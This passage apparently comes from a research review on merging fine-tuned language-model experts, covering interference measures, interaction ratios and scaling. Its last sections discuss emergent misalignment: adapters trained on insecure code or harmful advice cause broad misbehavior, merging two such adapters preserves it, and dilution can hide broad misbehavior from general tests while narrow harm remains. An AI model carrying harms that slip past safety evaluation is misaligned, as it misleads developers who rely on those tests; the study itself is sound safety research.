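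Liu and colleagues found much smaller effects with other experts of the same size. Adding DARE to task arithmetic raised the average score from 41.9% to 42.8% for Qwen and lowered it from 76.0% to 75.9% for Mistral. These tests don't compare different model sizes, so they can't confirm or refute the trend that Yu and colleagues reported. They do show that a safe drop rate depends on the experts as well as model size. The Localize-and-Stitch results in MergeBench, which came from keeping the most important entries instead of random ones, are weak evidence for the opposite trend.

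### Predicting merge success from the weights

If angles measured interference well, they would predict which experts merge well. *Demystifying Mergeability* tested this on all 190 pairs of 20 CLIP experts, using five merging rules. For each pair, the study computed 28 measures, including the cosine and lengths of the task vectors, the overlap of their subspaces, and the similarity of the experts' internal activations and loss gradients. It then fitted a weighted sum of these measures to the merged models' normalized accuracy. To test the predictions, it held out all 19 pairs involving one task, fitted the weights on the rest, and repeated this for every task.

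The correlation between predicted and actual success was between 0.45 and 0.70, so the measures explained roughly 20% to 50% of the variation. No single measure was good enough alone, and some that predicted success under one merging rule predicted failure under another. Similar gradients were the most consistent sign of a good merge. This fits the theory that merging approximates joint training, because tasks with similar gradients would also be easy to train together. But normalized accuracy counts what the base model could already do, so some of these measures may have reflected the base model's skill.

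Researchers also disagree about whether merging well is a property of a single expert. *Will it Merge?* (2026) treats it as one and scores each fine-tuned change by how well its knowledge survives merging with others. *Demystifying Mergeability* disputes this approach. The two views are partly compatible, because an expert could merge well more often than most and still fail with particular partners.

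In *PermDoRA*, Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026) argue that weight geometry isn't the main cause of interference. They trained adapters on separate subjects using Llama and Mistral models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, then merged two or three at a time. One merging rule averaged the adapters' changes directly, while the other averaged their directions and handled their lengths separately. Merged pairs of Llama adapters scored 0.53% on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, under both rules. Cosines and a measure of orthogonality were also weak predictors of how well merged adapters performed.

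The near-tie doesn't show that the angle between adapters is unimportant, because the test is weak. An accuracy of 0.53% is about five correct answers in a thousand, so real differences between merges would be hard to see. The individual Llama adapters had improved accuracy by only 1.1 percentage points on average. The two merging rules are also very similar, and if two adapters have the same length, both rules give the same direction whatever the angle between them.

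Lee and colleagues had more success predicting complete failures. They studied 22 merges of two to eight experts from four model families. Seven were destructive, with a score more than ten points below the base model's or a perplexity above 100, and the other fifteen stayed close to the base or improved on it. For each weight, the researchers computed the variance of the experts' changes, then averaged it over the feed-forward layers. With V for this average, K for the number of experts and c for a number that multiplies the average task vector, their score is

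score = c · √(V/K)

They first rescaled the task vectors to equal length. If that length is L, the vectors have d entries each, and their average cosine is q, then

V = (L²/d) · (1 − 1/K) · (1 − q)

The score is therefore proportional to the length of the task vectors but depends only weakly on their angle. Going from a cosine of 0 to 0.26 lowers it by 14%. Across the 22 merges, the score varied more than 2,000-fold, so most of the variation must have come from length unless some task vectors were almost parallel. A selection of the results is below, with scores in thousandths:

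| Merge | Score | Base model | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, mathematics and code | 4.94 | 56.3% | 37.1% |
| Qwen 7B, mathematics and code | 4.25 | 68.0% | 49.5% |
| Qwen 7B, mathematics and finance | 0.65 | 68.1% | 37.0% |
| DeepSeek 7B, mathematics and chat | 0.23 | 46.8% | 48.1% |
| Qwen 7B, code and code with instruction tuning | 0.19 | 68.1% | 39.3% |
| Qwen 7B, eight fine-tuned experts | 0.003 | 68.1% | 68.0% |

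A threshold of 1.9 caught five of the seven destructive merges with no false alarms. Lee and colleagues also used it to predict fourteen outcomes before testing the merged models, and got twelve right. The overall size of the experts' changes separated destructive merges from the rest about as well as the variance of those changes did. Measures of how often experts changed a weight in opposite directions were misleading, because destructive merges tended to have less of this conflict.

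If the task vectors of the 7-billion-parameter mathematics and code specialists had been orthogonal, dropping 90% of the entries would have made the merged change about 3.16 times as long. It became 2.85 times as long, which implies a cosine of about 0.26. The two vectors pointed partly in the same direction, but the merged model still lost 18.5 points.

One of the missed failures came from merging a code specialist with an instruction-tuned version of the same specialist. Their task vectors would have been nearly parallel. The merge applied half of their average change, so it was probably close to applying half of the code specialist's change alone. By default, the procedure also changed only the feed-forward layers and left the attention layers as they were in the base model. The model may have collapsed because it received only part of one large change, not because two behaviors competed.

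To isolate the effect of training, Lee and colleagues made two specialists from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, one trained on Japanese web pages and the other on biomedical abstracts. At a fixed learning rate, the score grew roughly with the square root of the amount of training, and merging was still harmless after each had trained on a billion tokens. They then trained the specialists for up to another billion tokens at five times the learning rate. Both got better at their own subjects, but merging them cut the benchmark average from 56.1% to 35.8%. The subjects and the model's size hadn't changed, so the extra training had made the specialists incompatible.

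These studies agree that neither the angle between task vectors nor the conflict between their signs is enough to predict a good merge. They disagree about whether the weights contain the information needed to predict one. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues blame nonlinear interactions inside the network, while Lee and colleagues predict most collapses from the weights alone. Much of this disagreement probably comes from what they measured. Lee and colleagues compared task vectors of very different sizes and looked for drops of at least ten points, whereas the adapters in PermDoRA came from one recipe and differed by small fractions of a point.

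Avoiding a collapse is also much easier than keeping the experts' skills. Lee and colleagues repaired the 7-billion-parameter mathematics and code merge by shrinking the combined change to 2.2% of its original length, mostly by removing small entries. This restored the benchmark average to 67.8%, but shrinking every entry by the same factor to reach the same length gave 68.1%. Both models scored close to the base model because their weights barely differed from its weights. On a harder mathematics test, the repaired model scored 30.2%, compared with 53.6% for the mathematics specialist.

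Differences in length may explain better than differences in angle why large models are easier to merge. If larger models need smaller changes to learn a task, as Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues suggest, their merges would collapse less often even if their task vectors had the same angles as in small models. In the closest size comparison in the table, where the changes are large at both sizes, the larger models have no clear advantage. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter merges of mathematics and code had similar scores and lost 19.2 and 18.5 points, respectively. This comparison is rough because only the smaller pair was instruction-tuned.

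## Measured interaction in the outputs of merged models

Zhu and colleagues tested whether two experts' effects add up in a merged model by comparing the merged model's predictions with the sum of the experts' separate effects. This tests the model's behavior directly, whereas the angle between the experts' task vectors doesn't reliably show whether their effects add up. They ran the test at several model sizes, and for at least one pair of tasks, the estimated interaction was larger at 7 billion parameters than at 1.5 billion.

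### How the interaction ratio works

Most experiments used Qwen2.5 models and rank-16 LoRA adapters. The first four tasks were mathematics, code, general instruction following and safety (how to respond to potentially harmful requests). The researchers trained each adapter on 3,000 examples and repeated the training with three random seeds.

A short task vector can look additive just because it hardly moves the model, so they rescaled the vectors at each model size to the same length. For each pair of tasks, A and B, they then built models of the form

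θ₀ + ατ_A + βτ_B

where α and β each took seven values from 0 to 1.2. This gives a 7-by-7 grid of 49 models. Thirty-six of them contain some of both task vectors, and the rest contain only one or neither.

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. If the effects of A and B add, the merged model's logits should equal

additive prediction = logits(α, 0) + logits(0, β) − logits(0, 0)

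The last term removes the base model's logits, which would otherwise be counted twice. The first two terms come from applying each task vector alone at the same strength as in the merge, so the measure doesn't count it as interaction when an expert's own effect grows out of proportion to its strength.

To compare the prediction with the merged model's real output, Zhu and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. For distributions p and q with average m = (p + q)/2, it is

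JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ q ln(q/m)

where the sums run over all tokens. The divergence is 0 if p and q are identical and reaches its maximum, about 0.69, if they have no likely tokens in common. The interaction ratio is then

interaction ratio = mean JSD(merged, additive prediction) / mean JSD(merged, base)

Both means cover all the prompts and the 36 merged models. The denominator is the merged model's total movement from the base.

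Suppose the only possible next tokens are "yes" and "no", and the base model gives each a probability of 50%. Experts A and B each raise "yes" to 75%. Each triples the odds of "yes", so the additive prediction is nine-to-one odds, or 90%. If the merged model gives "yes" a probability of 80%, its divergence is 0.010 from the prediction and 0.051 from the base model, so the interaction ratio is about 20%.

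The ratio doesn't show whether the interaction is harmful. In this example, the merged model did better than the additive prediction if the right answer was "no" and worse if it was "yes". A low ratio also doesn't show that behaviors are confined to their own inputs.

### What counts as a large interaction

Zhu and colleagues give several reference points for code prompts at 1.5 billion parameters:

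| Combined with a code task vector | Interaction ratio |
|---|---|
| Random direction of the same length | about 0.4% |
| Mathematics expert | 2.5% |
| Safety expert | 8.5% |
| Code expert from another training run | 9.3% |

They had expected two code experts to interact very little, but this combination had the highest ratio of the four. One likely reason is that the experts do the same job. Once one has made the model answer like a code expert, adding the other changes the outputs less, but the additive prediction counts the change twice. Adding two similar vectors also moves the model about twice as far in one direction, where its outputs may change less linearly. A high ratio can therefore come from duplication as well as conflict.

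They interpret the order of the four results to mean that interaction increases as the tasks become more closely related. That is plausible for the two ends of the table, but they have no independent evidence that code is more closely related to safety than to mathematics. The random direction is also an easy case, because if it barely changes the model's output, the code vector has almost nothing to interact with.

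The same merged models can look very different on other prompts:

| Prompts (1.5 billion parameters) | Ratio, code + math | Ratio, code + safety | Movement, code + math | Movement, code + safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2.9% | 3.0% | 0.081 | 0.186 |
| Code | 2.5% | 8.5% | 0.140 | 0.197 |
| Instructions | 1.7% | 9.3% | 0.063 | 0.175 |
| Safety | 4.2% | 6.2% | 0.047 | 0.310 |

On mathematics prompts, the two pairs had nearly the same ratio. The ratio varied more across prompts for a merge of safety and translation experts, where it was 3.8% on mathematics prompts and 38.7% on summarization prompts. A single interaction figure for a pair of tasks is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which prompts were used to measure it.

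The movement columns are more informative about containment than the ratios. On mathematics prompts, merging the code and safety experts, neither of which was trained on mathematics, moved the output more than twice as far as merging the code and mathematics experts. If the model had confined each behavior to its own inputs, this movement would be close to zero.

These figures cover only the first token of each answer. In a separate check on public prompts, the researchers supplied reference answers and measured the interaction over the whole sequence. The gap between the two pairs' ratios shrank from 6.9 to 3.7 percentage points on code prompts but grew from 0.4 to 1.9 on mathematics prompts. The near-tie on mathematics prompts is therefore partly due to measuring only the first token.

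Before training summarization and translation experts, the team predicted which of the new pairs would interact more than others. All eight predictions were correct when the results were averaged over six kinds of prompt, but only three were correct on mathematics prompts alone. Because the pairs share experts, the eight correct predictions are weaker evidence than eight independent successes would be, and a random labeling of the original tasks would get all eight right one time in twelve.

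### The difference between two pairs at three sizes

For the other model sizes, Zhu and colleagues report only how far the ratio for code and safety exceeded the ratio for code and mathematics. The table gives this difference in percentage points, with 95% intervals in parentheses:

| Prompts | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 6.2 (3.1 to 9.0) | 6.0 (4.1 to 7.9) | 9.5 (7.1 to 12.8) |
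| Instructions | 5.3 (3.7 to 6.7) | 7.6 (5.6 to 9.7) | 10.6 (9.2 to 11.9) |
| Safety | 5.5 (3.2 to 8.3) | 2.0 (0.0 to 4.1) | 3.9 (2.8 to 5.0) |
| Mathematics | 0.5 (−0.1 to 1.3) | 0.1 (−0.8 to 0.9) | 2.0 (0.6 to 3.2) |

The difference clearly grew on instruction prompts. The growth is less certain on code prompts, where the intervals for the smallest and largest models overlap. On safety prompts, the difference fell and then partly recovered.

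Zhu and colleagues call these results inconsistent with a simple capacity bottleneck, in which tasks interfere because a small network lacks room for all of them. There is good evidence for such a bottleneck in translation. *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation* (2022) reports much less interference between language pairs in a model with 176 million parameters than in smaller models. It also reports that in still larger models, training on one language pair began to improve translation for others.

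But the translation models learned all their languages in one training run, so training could move the languages into different weights wherever they interfered. Experts trained separately have no such pressure, so two of them may change the same useful features of the base model even if it has plenty of unused capacity. More capacity could therefore reduce interference in joint training without reducing it in merging.

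The difference between the two pairs could have grown because the ratio for code and safety rose or because the ratio for code and mathematics fell. Zhu and colleagues give the separate ratios only at 1.5 billion parameters, where the ratio for code and safety was 8.5% on code prompts and 9.3% on instruction prompts. A ratio can't be negative, so at 7 billion parameters the ratio for code and safety must be at least as large as the difference, which is 9.5% on code prompts and 10.6% on instruction prompts. The estimated interaction for this pair therefore rose, although the minimum increases are small and could be due to chance.

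The other pair may have moved in the opposite direction. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (Zhu, 2026), a follow-up study by the first of the three authors, compared the pairs at 7 billion parameters with both task vectors at full strength. The ratio for code and safety was 6 to 12 times the ratio for code and mathematics, depending on the training run. If that also held across the grid on code prompts, a difference of 9.5 points between the two ratios would imply about 10% to 11% for code and safety and 1% to 2% for code and mathematics. At 1.5 billion parameters, the ratios were 8.5% and 2.5%.

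This estimate is rough because it combines a grid average with measurements at a single point, but it suggests that increasing model size made one pair less additive and the other more additive. If larger models kept fine-tuned behaviors more separate, the ratio would fall for both pairs, because a safety vector that acted only on safety inputs would not affect code prompts.

Other differences between the models could also have affected the trend. The adapters had rank 16 at every size, so their capacity didn't grow in proportion to the model's. The researchers also chose the common length of the task vectors separately at each size, so the larger experts may have moved more or less than the smaller ones relative to their base weights. They tried full fine-tuning only at 0.5 billion parameters, where it produced smaller differences of 4.4 points on code prompts and 3.0 on instruction prompts.

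In Llama-3.1 at 8 billion parameters, the differences were 4.9 points on code prompts and 5.3 on instruction prompts. On code prompts, the gap between this model and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen is wider than the gap between the smallest and largest Qwen models. Model family can therefore matter as much as a 14-fold change in size. The results don't cover models above 8 billion parameters.

### The prompt format changes the result

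Developers usually test a fine-tuned model by putting each question in a template, a fixed piece of text that introduces the request and marks where the answer should start. Zhu and colleagues gave the 1.5-billion-parameter merges the same 60 public programming prompts in three formats:

| Format | Code + safety minus code + math |
|---|---|
| No template | 6.9 points |
| Alpaca, the template used to train the adapters | 0.3 points |
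| ChatML, a chat template the adapters had not trained on | 12.5 points |

They had predicted that ChatML would also shrink the difference. The interval with ChatML is wide, from 7.7 to 20.9 points, so ChatML may not have increased the difference, but it clearly didn't remove it.

Zhu's follow-up attributes the drop in the ratio to its denominator, the merged model's total movement. The Alpaca template increased this movement about 13-fold, from 0.025 to 0.32, without reducing the absolute size of the interaction. For example, if the interaction were 0.002 in both formats, the ratio would fall from 8% to 0.6%. Two rewordings of the template also lowered the ratio. Unrelated text of the same length had no consistent effect on the ratio because it increased both the movement and the interaction.

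Perhaps both experts have learned to respond to the training template, so it changes the merged model's answers strongly in ways that the experts' separate effects predict well. The interaction is then a small part of the total change. Zhu describes the interference as hidden, which is a fair description if users will write prompts in other formats. For a model that will only receive the training template, the low ratio is accurate because the two effects are close to additive.

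A benchmark in the training template can therefore show that a merge works in that format, but not whether it works in others. The template also protects less against interaction as developers merge more experts. At full strength in the Alpaca template, the interaction ratio was 0.3% for two experts, 20% for four and 82% for six.

Tests that run the code a model writes were too imprecise to show whether the two pairs differ in practice. Zhu and colleagues also calculated the interaction in the share of programming problems solved. The difference between the pairs was 4.1 points on one benchmark, with an interval from −2.4 to 12.6, and −0.1 points on another. Both results are compatible with no difference and with a moderate one.

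### Why an additive merge can still fail

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, averaged the weights of two fine-tuned models and found that each layer's features were often close to the average of the two models' features. Zhu later confirmed this for language models but found that small departures from the average build up. Each layer mostly passes on and amplifies the interaction it receives.

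Zhu then tried to delete the interaction partway through the network. In a merge of code and safety experts, later layers rebuilt about 99% of it after a deletion in the early layers, because both experts' changes were still in the weights. Only deletions near the last layer had a lasting effect on the output, so the interaction isn't stored in one place where it could be removed.

Removing the interaction between experts didn't repair a failed merge. Zhu combined six experts at 1.5 times their normal strength in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The individual experts scored about 0.9 on a code test, while the merged models from three training runs scored 0.40, 0.19 and 0.67. Zhu then repeatedly reset the merged models' hidden states (the numbers that one layer passes to the next) as they wrote each answer, using the values the states would have if the six experts' effects simply added. With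 this change, the models scored between 0.25 and 0.39.

The merged model was still broken even when its internal effects were additive. Zhu concludes that the experts' individual changes caused the damage and that the interaction only accompanied it. Merging at lower strengths caused less damage, which fits the earlier finding that the length of the task vectors predicts collapse better than the angle between them. A partial correction raised the code score in all three runs, though hardly at all in one, but it also made the models' predictions less like the experts'. This leaves open whether a more selective correction could help.

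The ratio was also a poor guide to which merging rule worked best. In the same six-expert merge, TIES had the highest interaction ratio, 0.93, and the best code score, 0.84, while task arithmetic had a ratio of 0.64 and scored 0.42. These ratios are hard to compare because each rule had its own additive prediction. When Zhu used one prediction for all the rules, their ratios were almost identical. The distance between the hidden states of the merged model and those of the experts was a far better guide to how the rules ranked, both in this merge and on mathematics and programming benchmarks with 7-billion-parameter models.

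These results help explain how larger merged models can get better benchmark scores without becoming more additive. An interaction can improve an answer or make it worse, and scores can rise just because the base model is better. The interaction ratio doesn't measure answer quality, so the two kinds of result don't conflict, but benchmark gains also can't serve as evidence of additive effects.

### Other comparisons across sizes

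Larger models don't always keep more of their benchmark performance when merged. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, averaged eight experts trained on language-understanding tests. The merged Qwen2.5 models scored lower than the experts by an average of 13.7% at 3 billion parameters, 17.4% at 7 billion and 19.0% at 14 billion. In T5, an older family, the average drop shrank from 29.0% in the smallest model to 20.0% in the largest.

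One test, WNLI, accounts for most of the increase in Qwen's average loss. It has only 71 yes-or-no questions, and the merged model's accuracy on it fell from 38.0% to 12.7% as model size increased, while the expert's rose from 73.2% to 84.5%. An accuracy of 12.7% is far below guessing, so the largest merged model must have been systematically wrong. Without WNLI, the average loss is nearly flat, at 8.8%, 9.2% and 9.6%. The Qwen results therefore don't show that larger models merge worse, but they show no benefit from size either.

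Cao and colleagues also found that merges tended to fail when the experts' hidden states were incompatible, while conflicts between their weight changes were only weakly related to failure. This agrees with Zhu's result that hidden states are a better guide than the interaction ratio.

A more direct test of additivity asks whether expert B's task vector has the same effect on a model that already contains expert A's. Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Watch Where You Linearize*, added a fifth of B's vector to expert A and recorded how A's outputs changed on its own inputs. They then tried to predict the change from the slope of the outputs in B's direction, which they calculated once at expert A's weights and once at the base weights. If the effects added, both slopes would work well. The table gives the cosine between the predicted and actual changes, where 1 means that they point the same way:

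| Model | Slope at expert A | Slope at the base model |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| Pythia, 410 million parameters | 0.92 | 0.23 to 0.68 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | 0.97 to 0.98 | 0.53 to 0.54 |

In the CLIP image models, B's effect on expert A pointed in a largely different direction from its predicted effect on the base model. The effects were therefore far from additive at every model size, and the cosine between them was lowest in the largest model. Such a small addition had little practical effect, however, changing only about 1% of the predicted labels in ViT-B/32.

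The base model was a better guide in Pythia, a family of language models. But the larger Pythia model's cosines come from only two pairs of experts and fall within the smaller model's range, so they don't show that additivity improved with size. Hidekel and Raviv describe their language-model tests as pilots.

The CLIP result also complicates the idea that larger models merge better because fine-tuning keeps them closer to the linear regime. In experiments by Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues, experts fine-tuned from the largest CLIP model lost the least accuracy when linearized at the base weights. Apparently, an expert can become easier to approximate linearly on its own task even if its response to another expert's task vector is no easier to predict from the base model.

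## What happens when misaligned models are merged

Emergent misalignment is a good test of whether models store fine-tuned behaviors separately, because training on narrow examples leads to broad misbehavior. If larger models are better at confining what they learn to the kind of inputs they were trained on, the broad misbehavior should decrease as models grow.

When two models have learned different harmful lessons and both misbehave broadly, the cause could be the same change in both models or two unrelated changes. Merging the models is a second way to test which it is, because averaging them would weaken unrelated changes but leave a shared one at full strength.

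### The broad effect at different model sizes

Many experiments use the misaligned models that Turner, Soligo and colleagues released with *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025). *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) cites that work as showing emergent misalignment consistently across model families and sizes. The effect may be stronger in very large models.

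Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, compared GPT-4o and 12 open models of 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, so that they could subtract the damage that any fine-tuning does. Each copy then completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times, such as one about how the speaker would respond to a betrayal. Another model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. The table shows how many points lower the insecure-code copy scored in two training runs:

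| Model | Parameters | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3 | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, base version | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29 |
| Llama-3.1 | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06 |
| Qwen3, base version | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00 |

Only the first two models showed a statistically significant effect in both runs. Three others showed one in the second run only, and the remaining seven open models, which had 4 to 120 billion parameters, showed none. Across all 13 models, the effect's correlation with model size was 0.67, mostly because of the models above 200 billion parameters. When the researchers instead trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned and the correlation rose to 0.90. But many of the sentence openings concern harm and safety, so these models' scores partly measure the behavior they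 were trained on.

Size can't be the only cause. The two versions of DeepSeek-V3.1 have the same number of parameters, yet the effect averaged 3.74 points in the version trained to be an assistant and 1.82 in the base version. Models that started out better aligned also lost more alignment. The learning rate matters too, and Schreiber and Goldstein chose a different one for each model. When they cut GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of the default, its misalignment fell by about three quarters, while it kept 98% of its performance on the insecure-code task.

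Smaller models show no clear trend. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models of 4 to 70 billion parameters on 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of misbehavior, such as deception and discrimination. They excluded test questions from the subject of the training data. With r₀ for the original model's rate of a misbehavior and r₁ for the fine-tuned model's, their score is

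shift = (r₁ − r₀) / (1 − r₀)

so 0 means no change and 1 means that the model always misbehaves. The average shift was 0.236 in Qwen3 at 8 billion parameters and 0.197 at 32 billion. In Gemma 3 it was 0.217 at 4 billion and 0.220 at 12 billion, which is effectively a tie.

The Qwen3 result conflicts with an earlier one. Schreiber and Goldstein cite experiments by Chua and colleagues (2025) in which Qwen3, after training on bad medical advice, gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time at 32 billion parameters and at most 9% of the time at 8 billion. The choice of datasets could explain the conflict. Fine-tuning also made many answers incoherent, twice as often in the smaller Qwen3 as in the larger one, and Domingues and colleagues could score only the coherent answers.

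None of these studies varies model size alone over a wide range. But Schreiber and Goldstein found that the largest models were the easiest to misalign broadly, the opposite of what we would expect if larger models were better at keeping narrow training from affecting their other behavior.

### Merging two misaligned adapters

Zhou and Rodolà merged two LoRA adapters, one trained on bad medical advice and the other on risky financial advice. Each adapter on its own caused emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehavior on questions unrelated to the training data. The researchers had both adapters for Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B.

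They measured the broad behavior with eight general questions, such as how to make money quickly or what to do about a difficult husband. They measured the narrow behavior with eight similar questions set in a hospital or in finance. For example, the person asking how to make money quickly is now a doctor or a financial advisor. A judge model rated each answer for alignment and coherence, and the misalignment rate is the share of coherent answers with an alignment score below 30 out of 100.

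A merge with mixing weight λ applies the change

(1 − λ) · (first adapter's change) + λ · (second adapter's change)

For comparison, the experimenters also mixed the medical adapter with a benign one, after scaling the benign adapter to the same length in each part of the network. The table shows how much of the broad misalignment survived:

| Share of the second adapter, λ | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
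|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, second adapter also misaligned | 89% | 91% | 83% | 96% | 95% |
| Qwen, second adapter benign | 78% | 62% | 37% | 10% | 1% |
| Llama, second adapter also misaligned | 92% | 86% | 88% | 83% | 92% |
| Llama, second adapter benign | 77% | 45% | 19% | 5% | 1% |

When both adapters were misaligned, the merged model kept 83% to 96% of the broad misbehavior at every mixture tested. When a misaligned adapter was merged with a benign one in equal parts, almost none of the misbehavior remained.

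The rows use different baselines. For two misaligned adapters, 100% is the weighted average of their separate misalignment rates. The benign rows match figures that Zhou and Rodolà calculate from the undiluted medical adapter's rate. Using a weighted average for the benign rows too, with the benign adapter's rate set to zero, would raise Qwen's 37% to 53% and its 1% to 2%, but the contrast at an equal mix would still be very large.

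A component common to both harmful adapters would explain this pattern. Suppose the medical adapter's change is m + a and the financial adapter's is m + b, where m causes the broad misbehavior and a and b are specific to each subject. An equal merge gives

(m + a)/2 + (m + b)/2 = m + (a + b)/2

Averaging two misaligned adapters, m + a and m + b, keeps their shared part m at full strength and halves a and b. Averaging m + a with a benign adapter c gives (m + a + c)/2, which halves m too. Half of m evidently isn't enough to cause much broad misbehavior.

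This can happen even if the two adapters change different weights, because different weight changes can have the same effect on later layers. In either case, the two adapters' harmful effects are not independent of each other.

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) merged four adapters trained separately on insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports advice. Their sum raised the log-probability of prewritten misaligned answers by 115.6, compared with 128.2 for one adapter trained on all four subjects together. But an adapter trained on a mixture of benign data raised it by 115.2, so this measure mostly reflects something other than misalignment. When Nadaf subtracted the change in log-probability of aligned answers, the merged adapters leaned further toward misalignment than the jointly trained one. This is loosely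 consistent with the finding that merging misaligned adapters preserves their broad misbehavior.

### A diluted adapter can look safer than it is

As Zhou and Rodolà mixed more of a benign adapter into a misaligned one, the broad misbehavior faded before the narrow harm that the misaligned adapter had been trained to do. When the benign adapter made up 40% of the merge, Qwen's medical adapter kept 10% of its broad misalignment but 37% of its harmful behavior on medical questions.

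The researchers compared how well the narrow and broad behaviors survived at seven mixing weights for each of the four harmful adapters. The narrow behavior survived significantly better in 22 of the 28 comparisons, and the broad behavior did so in none. Most of the other six had either very little dilution or so much that neither behavior remained. When the researchers repeated the test on Llama with a mathematics adapter and a retrieval adapter, the narrow behavior again survived significantly better in 22 of 28 comparisons, and the broad behavior in none.

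A developer who merges a suspicious adapter with benign ones and then tests the merged model only with general questions could therefore conclude that it is safe even though it still gives bad medical advice.

The judging looks reliable. A second judge model agreed well with the first on 621 answers (Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.79), and one human agreed with it on 90% of 62 answers. Changing the cutoffs for alignment and coherence left between 19 and 22 significant gaps and never reversed one. The questions are a weaker point, because the roughly 1,400 coherent answers in each comparison cover only a few questions, and Zhou and Rodolà wrote the financial ones themselves. They recommend treating the medical results as the main evidence.

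The outcome also depends on the benign adapter's strength. Scaling it to match the harmful adapter kept both the broad and the narrow misbehavior measurable. Without this scaling, the mathematics adapter gave the same result, but a retrieval adapter that strongly aligned the model removed both behaviors at a share of only 10%. The merging rule also mattered. At a 10% share on Qwen, averaging preserved 85% of both behaviors, while TIES preserved 48% of the broad misbehavior and 66% of the narrow.

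Zhou and Rodolà suggest that the two behaviors are encoded differently, with more redundancy for the narrow one. But a single mechanism could also make them fade at different rates. Suppose the adapter raises one internal quantity from 0 to 1, and a question gets a harmful answer once that quantity passes the question's threshold. With invented thresholds spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.8 for medical questions and from 0.6 to 0.9 for general ones, dilution would have these effects:

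| Strength of the harmful adapter | Medical questions answered harmfully | General questions answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 75% | 90% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 0% |

The broad behavior disappears first here, even though the model has only one change to store. Real questions do seem to differ in this way. Askin and colleagues found that models misbehaved more often on questions that a judge rated as leaving more room for a harmful but coherent answer. The dilution results are a good reason to test for narrow harms directly, but they are weak evidence that a model stores narrow and broad harm separately.

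### Keeping only some of the weight changes

To find out which weight changes carry the misbehavior, Zhou and Rodolà kept only some entries of a harmful adapter's change and set the rest to zero. They kept either the largest entries or the same number chosen at random:

| Entries kept | Qwen, broad | Qwen, narrow | Llama, broad | Llama, narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest 50% | 88% | 94% | 87% | 99% |
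| Largest 25% | 74% | 86% | 57% | 80% |
| Random 50% | 1% | 7% | 1% | 6% |
| Random 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |

They conclude that the large entries carry both behaviors. This would rule out the idea that the broad misbehavior comes from the tiny changes that a merging rule like TIES would trim away.

However, the random test also weakens the adapter. Keeping a random quarter of the entries at their original values preserves, on average, only a quarter of the change's squared length. The largest quarter of the entries contains much more, and would contain about 72% if the entries followed a bell curve.

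Random removal and dilution by a benign adapter gave similar results, as we would expect if strength is what matters:

| Remaining strength | Method | Qwen, broad | Llama, broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | Random entries kept | 48% | 36% |
| 75% | Mixed with a benign adapter | 51% | 30% |
| 50% | Random entries kept | 1% | 1% |
| 50% | Mixed with a benign adapter | 1% | 1% |

Zhou and Rodolà found that DARE, which enlarges the surviving entries, was one of the gentlest merging rules. They don't mention enlarging the surviving entries in the random test, so the collapse neither conflicts with the earlier DARE results nor shows that small entries are unimportant.

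The same problem affects their main evidence for redundancy. They kept random subsets of each adapter at five densities with three seeds, and the narrow behavior survived better than the broad behavior in all 30 comparisons. When they kept 60% of the entries, Qwen retained about 30% of the narrow behavior and at most about 10% of the broad behavior. These figures are close to those for a merge that was 40% benign, so the subset experiment probably repeats the dilution experiment in another form.

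### A skill that merging could not assemble

Merging can also fail when neither adapter has the behavior in question. Zhou and Rodolà studied activation oracles, which are adapters that let a language model read another model's internal activations and answer questions about them. One adapter was trained on classification questions, another on questions about the other model's hidden instructions, and a third, the joint oracle, on both.

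The test was to find a secret word that the other model had learned to conceal, a task none of the adapters had trained on. The experimenters counted only prompts for which the unmodified base model didn't already reveal the word. On an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the joint oracle found the word 23.7% of the time, while neither single-task adapter exceeded 9.5%. Merges of the two scored between 6.2% and 12.6%, whichever merging rule and proportions the experimenters used. The best merge kept 84% of the joint oracle's ability to classify but only 53% of its ability to find secret words.

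The two adapters' changes were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity of 0.08 on Qwen and 0.04 on Gemma-2, though both values are far above chance for vectors this large. If near-orthogonality were enough for clean merging, these adapters should have combined well.

Zhou and Rodolà then looked for the weighted sum of the two adapters that came closest to the joint oracle's change. The best sum reproduced only 37% of the squared length of that change on Qwen and 30% on Gemma. With this sum, Qwen found 9.7% of the words. Its accuracy rose almost linearly to 23.7% as they added back the missing part, but with the missing part alone, Qwen found none.

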